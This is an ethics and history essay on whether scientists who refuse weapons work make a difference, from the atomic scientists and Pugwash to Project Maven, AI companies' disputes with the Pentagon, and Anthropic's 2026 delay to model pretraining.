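In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) measures the good or harm people do in a job by subtracting what their replacements would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she adds only one. An engineer at an oil company harms nobody by taking the job if a replacement would have caused the same emissions. MacAskill concludes that it is often better to take a well-paid job in a controversial industry, such as arms, and give much of the salary away than to take a lower-paid job in a harmless industry.

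But MacAskill does not extend this to working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He doubts that a morally sensitive person could do such work, and thinks there are strong reasons against it besides its consequences. A camp guard may be as easy to replace as an oil engineer, so even he does not think being replaceable excuses everything.

### An invented weapons project

In an invented example, a weapons project has posts for ten specialists, who would complete the required 240 months of specialist labour in 24 months. Only twelve people in the country have the skills, and nobody can train more in time. Six of the project's tasks each need a full-time specialist, so it cannot continue with fewer than six.

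| Refusals | Specialists still willing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 12 to 10 | Finished in 24 months |
| 3 | 9 | Finished in about 27 months |
| 4 | 8 | Finished in 30 months |
| 6 | 6 | Finished in 40 months |
| 7 or more | 5 or fewer | Work stops |

One refusal does not affect the project, because it has two people to spare. Three refusals delay it by almost three months, and seven stop the work. When three refuse, none of them could have caused the delay alone, but the project would have finished on time if any one of them had accepted.

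A scientist usually has to decide without knowing what the others will do. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that exactly two colleagues will refuse. That possibility alone means her refusal would cause an average delay of about eight days, even though it will probably achieve nothing.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference*, applies this kind of reasoning to harms that many people cause together. One shopper who buys a chicken probably won't affect how many the shop orders, but might make the purchase that triggers another order. Nefsky, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, considers what people should do when no single choice seems to matter, and she has criticised Kagan for assuming that such a trigger always exists. Haze from thousands of factories, for example, may get worse without any one particle making a visible difference. Kagan's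 reasoning suits a weapons project better than it suits haze, because a project with a limited number of qualified people does have a point at which it runs short of them.

The result depends heavily on how easily the project can find new people. If it could train a replacement in six months, three refusals would delay it by only about 18 days. The example also assumes that specialists are interchangeable, but the best ones are not. Nobody knows how long other Americans would have taken to find Teller and Ulam's design for the H-bomb.

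### George the chemist

In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which refusing would make things slightly worse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the older chemist points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will probably pursue the research more zealously.

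Utilitarians, who judge actions by how much happiness they produce, would apparently tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons, and utilitarians ask him to give it up just because of what another chemist would do. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between people's actions and their deepest convictions.

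Williams accepted that integrity can be outweighed. In his companion example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though not simply because more prisoners would survive. But he offered no rule for telling whether a person's situation is more like Jim's or George's.

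The atomic scientists may have faced both Jim's situation and George's. In 1940, a refugee physicist who feared that Hitler would get a bomb first had reason to think, like Jim, that refusing to take part could lead to many other people's deaths. By the end of 1944 the threat of a German bomb had gone, and a physicist who stayed only because others would finish the job anyway was in a position much closer to George's.

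Williams also thought George's choice was too private to influence anyone else, but the most famous atomic scientists could influence others by refusing. When Otto Hahn and seventeen colleagues refused in 1957 to work on nuclear weapons, West Germany's chancellor felt he had to meet some of them within days.

### Jonathan Glover and the bean bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, Glover agreed with the utilitarians that an act is not wrong if it has no effect on the outcome. But he thought people were much too quick to assume that their acts had no effect.

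One mistake is to compare a contribution with the whole problem. A donation will not end a famine, but it may save somebody's life. Another is to ignore effects that are too small to notice. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. The villagers still go hungry, but nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and *Bean Counting* (Futility Closet, 2013) quotes Glover's description of the bandits leaving "pleased to have done no harm".

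Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm. Together they stole 10,000 beans, so each one's share is a hundred beans, which is a whole lunch. This is a good answer to anyone in a huge organisation who thinks a tiny contribution counts for nothing. Most people who worked on the Manhattan Project could have said their part was too small to matter.

It does not answer the replaceability argument, however. If another bandit were waiting outside the village to replace anyone who dropped out, the villagers would lose their lunch whatever one bandit decided. Kagan objects to counting shares for a similar reason. Belonging to a group that causes harm does not show that one member's act made any difference to the harm.

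Glover's idea of a spiral applies more directly to refusal. A small political party that loses a few votes looks less worth voting for, so it loses more. In the same way, one refusal may make the next one easier, but only if other people hear about it. Joseph Rotblat's refusal could not start a spiral at Los Alamos, because he had to keep his reasons secret.

Many people respond to the replaceability argument by asking what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Glover did not find this convincing, because the answer depends on how we describe the behaviour. Nobody would have nuclear weapons if every scientist refused to build them, but the result would be very different if everyone refused except the scientists working for Hitler.

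Glover also recognised a danger in his own view. If people believed that harmless-looking acts were acceptable whenever they made no difference, they would use bad arguments to excuse terrible behaviour, so he considered whether it might be better to keep the view secret. Scientists who want to protect their careers or work on an exciting problem have a strong motive to believe they are replaceable, so they should be suspicious of the argument when it suits them.

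Christensen answers the arms dealers' version differently, arguing that a sale to an oppressive regime can harm the regime's victims through what the sale expresses as well as through the weapons. Another country can supply the same guns, but each new seller adds to this second harm. A famous scientist who joins a weapons project may do something similar by giving it respectability that a less famous replacement could not.

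### Who takes the jobs

Rotblat was easy to replace, and Los Alamos tested the bomb less than seven months after he sailed for England. Rogaway mentions a 1969 work stoppage at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coordinated with thirty other universities, that called for research to move from military purposes to human needs. But he also points out that American weapons companies always found the recruits they needed.

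This is strong evidence that an ordinary engineer who refuses weapons work is easy to replace, but weaker evidence about people with rare skills or about what would have happened if far more people had refused.

Surveys suggest that AI researchers object to some kinds of military work much more than others. In autumn 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58% strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Far fewer objected to work on military logistics. In November 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of 160 AI professionals in the United States. More of them felt positive than negative about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, and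 many were neutral.

Neither survey shows how many people would give up a job. Both predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the AI boom that followed ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed a lot. But even if most researchers still refuse to work on autonomous weapons, an army may need only the minority who are willing.

### Google and Project Maven

The best-known joint refusal in computing began in 2018, when Google employees learned that their company was helping with Project Maven. The Pentagon had set up the project in 2017 to use AI to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Several thousand employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

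The protest worked, at least inside Google. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. It also published AI principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Other companies took over the work. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, became the main contractor for Maven's software. In 2024 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. Amazon and Microsoft also worked on the project.

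Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and a colleague justified the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI, and said democracies should lead. That July the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Google's staff had more power than Rotblat because they acted together and in public, and because the company feared losing them. They changed their employer's policy for several years but could not stop Maven, because the Pentagon did not depend on Google. In the invented project, this would be like emptying one company's posts while other companies still had plenty of willing specialists.

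### AI companies and defence ministries

Companies that sell AI and computing power can also refuse particular uses of them. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after newspapers reported that the unit was using Microsoft's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it did not allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance of civilians. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

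A larger dispute broke out in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

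One rival, xAI, had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and within hours of Trump's order another, OpenAI, announced an agreement to supply models for classified networks.

OpenAI took over on slightly different terms from those Anthropic had refused. It said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that the wording would hold the Pentagon to this, and a few days later OpenAI announced changes to make the limits on surveillance more explicit. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had meanwhile signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The Pentagon still got AI, but Anthropic's refusal probably made OpenAI more careful about the limits in its own contract. Anyone who makes the replaceability argument overlooks such effects if they assume that a replacement will do exactly the same work.

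### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well it behaves as people intend.

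This was a postponement rather than a refusal, and Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But the delay raises the same question about a company that refusal raises about a scientist, since competitors can carry on while it waits. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

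The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated with a model that the six-week pause in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the pause's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

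The estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive and leaves out how much safer the extra work makes the next model. If six weeks of better security prevents somebody from stealing the model, the delay is worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

It also leaves out Anthropic's other measures. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects that include alignment. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on more powerful AI. Lifland expects that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by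 about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Finally, the 2-to-3-day figure does not measure whether other companies will follow Anthropic's example. Amodei believes they often do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, a scientist who turns down a job and explains why can influence the employer even if someone else easily fills the post. But Amodei is describing his own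 company's success and gives no figures. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

It is too early to tell whether Anthropic's six-week delay in model training has influenced anyone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI called for guardrails on the same day, but that does not show that Anthropic persuaded it. Axios reported that OpenAI had already paused some of its own training that summer after a security breach involving the AI company Hugging Face. Competitors could use the six weeks to catch up, which might make Anthropic less willing to delay again.

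After some earlier slowdowns at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not just occasional decisions by one company. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic also thinks a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined it and could prove they had slowed down.

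*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes a joint limit. AI companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and the companies would then cap the share they spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting.

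## Did the atomic scientists change nuclear policy?

Scientists who cannot stop a project by refusing to join it may still be able to change what governments do with it. The atomic scientists had less success at this than people who cite them as a model often assume. They won one important fight, over who would run atomic energy in the United States, but lost the two they cared about most, over international control and the hydrogen bomb. They also contributed to later treaties, but how much is hard to measure because governments had their own reasons for signing them.

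### Civilian control in the United States

In October 1945 the May-Johnson bill looked certain to pass. Truman wanted it passed quickly, and General Groves testified that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The House Military Affairs Committee closed its hearings after a single day. Scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge then protested so strongly that the committee reopened the hearings and began to revise the bill. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some of them talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. Truman eventually dropped the bill, and on 1 August 1946 he signed the McMahon bill instead. The resulting Atomic Energy Act put both weapons and peaceful research under the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

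The scientists had plenty of help. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, a large trade union federation and the Farm Bureau among their allies, and many Americans disliked the idea of army control in peacetime anyway. But without the scientists' protests, the House might well have passed the original bill before any of these groups had organised.

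The atomic scientists got less than they wanted. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that last-minute changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, which the scientists had disliked in the May-Johnson bill. Under Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission held almost the entire stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces held nearly every weapon, though they still needed the president's authority to use one.

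Some of the campaigners were soon disappointed in the commission. In 1948 Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for the McMahon bill, wrote a furious letter to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, he accused the commission of avoiding anything that might upset "ultraconservative members of the Congress" or the armed forces. Civilian control did not mean fewer bombs either, since the commission went on to make tens of thousands.

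### The failure of international control

The scientists' larger hope was to prevent an arms race by putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. They had an early chance to shape American policy in January 1946, when a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked Lilienthal and four other consultants to draw up a plan. Oppenheimer, the only physicist among them, supplied much of the reasoning in the Acheson-Lilienthal report that March.

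The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each country meant to make electricity or bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving only safer activities to individual countries. Any mine or enrichment plant run by a country would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, other countries would still have plants on theirs.

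Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added that countries that broke the rules must face punishment, and that no great power could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. In 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the American approach by 40 votes to 6, but this achieved nothing because the Soviet Union was one of the six.

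Many scientists blamed Baruch's changes and the way American diplomats defended them. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) printed a statement by some members that it was a mistake to offer the plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and that the Acheson-Lilienthal proposals were still sound. Their criticism of the diplomacy had merit, but Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was very unlikely to let foreigners own Soviet mines under any version of the plan. The scientists' considerable influence on the American offer did not extend to the Soviet reply.

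### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949 the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had better access to the government than Franck or Szilard ever had. The Atomic Energy Commission had asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start an all-out effort to build the weapon. All eight members at the meeting said no. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written reluctantly that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

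The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that only a full test could show whether an atomic bomb would make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse, but it gave a determined effort to build a hydrogen bomb "a better than even chance" of success within five years. Once the deuterium ignited, designers could make the bomb more powerful by adding more of it. Deuterium is cheap, so the only limit on the bomb's power would be how large a device an aircraft or ship could carry.

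The moral argument was that a bomb able to devastate hundreds of square miles would be far too big for any military target, so using it would mean killing huge numbers of civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce one. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but recommended only that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Like Bethe, they thought other countries could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

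The majority argued that an American H-bomb would not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. If the Soviet Union did build one, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs. The committee's members opposed the H-bomb partly because they thought the country had enough atomic bombs. They still wanted that stock to grow, and in the same report they recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and increasing efforts to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield.

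Oppenheimer and Fermi had changed their position since June 1945, when they told the government that scientists had no special competence in such questions. Their moral language made it easier for opponents to dismiss the advice as politics. But a purely technical objection would not have lasted, because Teller and Ulam solved the main design problem of the hydrogen bomb less than 18 months later.

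The committee reviewed its advice in December and nobody wanted to change it. The Atomic Energy Commission was split. Its *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949) records that it told Truman it could not finally settle the matter itself, although it normally took full responsibility for decisions about new weapons. Truman turned to Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson. In a meeting of about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, he asked them whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and approved the work.

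Truman had many reasons to overrule the committee. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, notes that Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia and China, and that the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin and now had an atomic bomb. York nevertheless thought the committee had been basically correct. He argued that even if the Soviet Union had built the H-bomb first, the United States could have caught up before the lead mattered.

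The scientists also lacked public support this time because their advice was secret. The committee had asked the government to release enough information for a public statement. Most Americans learned that a decision was pending only shortly before Truman made it.

### Linus Pauling and the 1963 test ban

The chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the Manifesto, appealed to the public instead. In May 1957 he and two colleagues wrote a petition calling for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. They argued that fallout damaged people's health and would cause more children to be born with serious defects, and that an agreement would be easier to reach while only three countries had the bomb. In January 1958 Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen, presented the petition to the United Nations with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries.

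Other scientists defended testing. In May 1954, less than three months after the Bravo test, the General Advisory Committee (1954) called tests one of the most important parts of the American weapons programme. Rabi, who had called the H-bomb evil, was by then the committee's chairman.

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista stresses disagreements among scientists in his commentary in Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), a collection on the history of Pugwash. Pauling and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov warned of genetic damage to future generations from fallout, while government scientists in both countries said the doses would do no lasting harm. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller disagreed about the test ban. Evangelista concludes that governments acted on fallout because of public outcry, not because experts had reached a consensus.

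The experts were more useful in working out how to detect secret tests. In the summer of 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 posts on land could pick up most tests. Later American data suggested that the network would miss more underground explosions than the scientists had thought, because small ones look like earthquakes. The two governments then argued for years about how many inspections to allow. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed using sealed automatic earthquake detectors ("black boxes") so that fewer visits by foreigners would be needed. The Soviet government took up the idea, but the two sides still could not agree on the number of inspections.

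In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided the problem of underground tests by allowing them. Their treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This ended most of the fallout that had frightened people. It did much less to slow the arms race, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the strongest rival explanation for the treaty, because it gave Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev an urgent reason to improve relations. Kraft and Sachse also point to research on the magazine editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between the two men in the months before the treaty. But the crisis does not explain why they chose a test ban rather than some other agreement. A test ban was the obvious choice after years of public anxiety about fallout, which scientists such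 as Pauling had done much to create. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reportedly gave more credit to Pauling and two protest groups than to government officials. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962 for his campaign against testing.

### Pugwash and the later treaties

Joseph Rotblat, who ran Pugwash from 1959 to 1973, believed it had helped prepare the way for the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The 1968 treaty was meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. Rotblat thought the conferences worked because scientists already trusted one another's integrity. In a passage that Nickerson quotes, he said this trust let them use "rational analysis and objective inquiry" on largely political problems.

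The case for Pugwash's influence is strongest on missile defence. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, American scientists argued that defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's shield. In 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still told President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. But five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the United States that allowed each country only two small defended areas. Evangelista's 1999 book *Unarmed Forces* traces how Soviet scientists heard the American argument at such meetings and brought it back to the Soviet Union.

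Soviet scientists were in a good position to do this. The state chose them for their political reliability and questioned them after each conference, so they had less freedom to criticise their government than Americans did, but much better access to it. Fewer people could influence Soviet policy, but an idea that reached them could go directly to the country's leaders, which Evangelista calls "the paradox of state strength". He found in Soviet archives that Khrushchev had overruled his foreign ministry, which preferred more obedient peace organisations, after Leo Szilard persuaded him that Pugwash was worthwhile.

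Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds about missile defence. It was expensive, it did not work well, and the United States was starting to build a system that might work better. Pugwash probably helped Soviet officials see why a limit could be in their interest, but the treaty might have come about without Pugwash's help.

The evidence that scientists affected the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker. Kraft and Sachse cite a historian who credits Pugwash with ideas that influenced it, but both superpowers already had their own reasons to keep the bomb from other countries, and both were especially worried about West Germany.

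Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the world disarmament movement, also finds that campaigners influenced policy, but he gives most of the credit to mass protest and treats Pugwash as one part of a much larger movement. His account fits the test ban better than the ABM Treaty, which dealt with a technical question that drew far fewer protesters.

More recent historians are wary of this question. Until the mid-1990s the main historian of Pugwash was Rotblat, who had an obvious interest in its success. Kraft and Sachse add that its members preferred to settle delicate matters in conversation and leave little on paper, so historians cannot trace most of their ideas into government. They suggest judging Pugwash partly by how long it has lasted. That is a weak test, because governments could find the conferences useful for watching the other side without taking any advice from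 them.

Kraft and Sachse also doubt Rotblat's account of how the meetings worked. Participants never really put their national loyalties aside, and they constantly postured for one bloc or the other. Kraft and Sachse call the claim that scientists could rise above politics a myth, though a useful one, because it gave people a reason to attend, and to keep attending when relations were bad.

Governments could also influence the scientists. In 1964 Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused to arrange the usual presidential greeting for a Pugwash conference. After the next conference, the American physicist Bernard Feld wrote that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would, because he felt Washington was treating the meeting as a test.

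Money caused a similar problem. Zaidi's *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* describes how Cyrus Eaton, who had paid for the first three conferences, wanted to invite a wider range of thinkers and openly attacked American foreign policy. The scientists in charge wanted quiet meetings on narrower subjects. They eased Eaton out and wrote an official history that presented him mainly as a host and funder. Zaidi thinks they were defending their own kind of politics rather than keeping politics out of science.

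By the early 1960s Pugwash's leaders had come to regard Russell, Pauling and Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved. By then the organization was attracting people close to Western governments, such as Henry Kissinger. It had gained access partly by becoming more cautious than the Manifesto that led to its founding.

### Warheads at the peak and now

The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the total at 12,187 in January 2026, a fall of about 83%. Most of the fall came before 2010, when Kristensen and his colleagues estimated that 22,600 remained.

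These totals are little help in judging whether scientists made a difference. The number of warheads rose for thirty years after the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, but it might have risen further if nobody had protested. It fell steeply as the Cold War ended, for reasons that included Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the Soviet Union's collapse. Scientists may deserve some indirect credit for that fall, though nobody can calculate how many warheads their influence accounts for. Gorbachev was among the leaders who said Pugwash's work had been useful, and his foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Cherniaev, supported it.

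The total number of warheads keeps falling only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling retired ones. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 during 2025, to about 9,745, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and SIPRI expects the overall total to start rising again (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

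### The price of speaking out

Oppenheimer is the best-known of the atomic scientists who were punished. In November 1953 the former staff director of Congress's atomic energy committee wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and in December the Atomic Energy Commission sent him a list of charges. Most were about his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, but one was that he had opposed the H-bomb.

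A board of three heard the case in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he thought Oppenheimer loyal but would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and trusted more. The board agreed that Oppenheimer was loyal and had kept secrets well, but voted two to one against him. The majority called his conduct over the H-bomb disturbing. On 29 June, a day before his clearance would have expired, the commission upheld the result by four votes to one, ending his career as a government adviser.

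The commission said it was punishing Oppenheimer for defects of character, not for his opinions about weapons. It had some evidence, because he admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend who had approached him on behalf of a Soviet contact. But the government had known about the lie for years and kept using his advice. The hearing was also unfair. The FBI had listened in on his conversations with his lawyers, and the board saw documents that his lawyers could not. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because of the flawed process.

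A scientist could oppose the H-bomb without being ruined. Rabi had condemned it in stronger words than Oppenheimer, yet he kept his clearance and took over as the committee's chairman. Oppenheimer was easier to attack because of his past, and he had made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman. Other scientists with a similar past could conclude that opposing the weapon was risky for them too.

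Governments punished other scientists too. The French government dismissed Frédéric Joliot-Curie as head of its atomic energy commission in 1950, after he said he would not help make weapons for a war against the Soviet Union. The US State Department refused Pauling a passport in 1952, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee ordered him to name the people who had helped collect signatures for his petition. He refused, and the subcommittee backed down. Sakharov lost his access to secret work in 1968 after his essay on peace and freedom was published abroad, and the Soviet government later exiled him to the closed city of Gorky for almost seven years.

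### When scientists' advice counted

The scientists had more influence when the people in charge had not yet made up their minds. Few members of Congress had firm views about atomic energy in October 1945, so a few dozen young physicists with time to explain it could change what Congress decided. The General Advisory Committee may well have been right to oppose the H-bomb, but President Truman thought he had no choice and went ahead with it.

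The scientists also needed allies who could make a politician lose votes. They could supply the facts about fallout, but parents who worried about their children's milk made those facts matter to Kennedy. Scientists could get this kind of help only when the subject was public, so anyone who gives advice in secret is at a serious disadvantage.

When a policy depended on a rival country, scientists had to persuade both governments or find something both already wanted. Szilard, Franck and Bohr had hoped that understanding the danger would be enough to bring the two sides together, but in 1946 it was not. By 1972 both sides had large arsenals and were tired of paying for more, and an argument scientists had been making for eight years gave them a reason to stop building one kind of weapon.

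## How far the atomic bomb resembles computing and cryptography

Most computer scientists work in very different conditions from the Manhattan Project's scientists, who served one government and built one weapon. At least five differences affect what computer scientists owe the public.

| | The atomic bomb | Computing and cryptography | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A weapon from the start | Tools with many uses | Weakens the duty to refuse whole fields of work, though not particular projects |
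| Employer | One government project | Many companies, universities and agencies | Weakens refusal as a way of stopping work, but strengthens the duty to speak |
| Materials | Scarce uranium and plutonium | Software that anyone can copy | Strengthens the duty to think before releasing anything |
| Harm | Sudden and visible | Gradual and often hidden | Strengthens the duty to find the harm and explain it |
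| Opinion | Wide agreement that nuclear war would be a disaster | Dispute over whether surveillance or encryption is the greater danger | Changes the duty, because experts must defend their values as well as report facts |

### What each difference changes

A designer at Los Alamos knew what the bomb was for, but someone who makes databases faster usually doesn't know how the result will be used, because hospitals, shops and spy agencies may all use it. If computer scientists refused all work that an army could use, they would have very little left to do.

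This excuses work on a general technique, but not every use of it. An engineer who adapts a database to track political suspects knows the customer and the purpose about as well as the Los Alamos designers did. Rogaway quotes General Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Keeping such records for ordinary business reasons, as telephone companies do, is quite different from using them to choose targets.

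Computer scientists also have more employers to choose from and more freedom to explain why they left one. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos under orders to keep his reasons secret. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post, which drew 169 million views. In it, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself.

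The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised anyone could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". It is fair to doubt how well Coxon knew Anthropic in that time, but Coxon had worked in the industry for much longer.

Computer scientists and cryptographers who are free to speak publicly and refuse work have less excuse for silence than a young physicist whom the army could have drafted. But their refusals prevent less, because a competitor can take over the work, as happened when Google gave up Project Maven. NSA employees are much closer to the atomic scientists' position. They work in secret for one government, and Edward Snowden faced criminal charges for telling the public what he knew.

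The difference in materials affects when a scientist has to act. A physicist who published a discovery in 1940 gave other countries a step towards a bomb, but they still needed uranium and enormous factories. A programmer who publishes a finished hacking tool gives it to everyone and cannot take it back. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* imagines that physicists discover a nuclear bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone who understands the principles can build from Model T engine parts. Inspecting mines would be useless in that world, and Leo Szilard's case for secrecy would be far stronger.

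Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Computer scientists therefore can't count on a government to limit the damage after they release software. Easy copying also helps defenders, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers in a few days.

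Surveillance is harder to see than a destroyed city. Rogaway asks how many copies of an email he sends to a colleague will be stored, which programs will analyse them, and whether the message could lead to a tax audit or a rejected grant application. He says that no single person knows all the answers. The public therefore depends on experts to explain what is happening.

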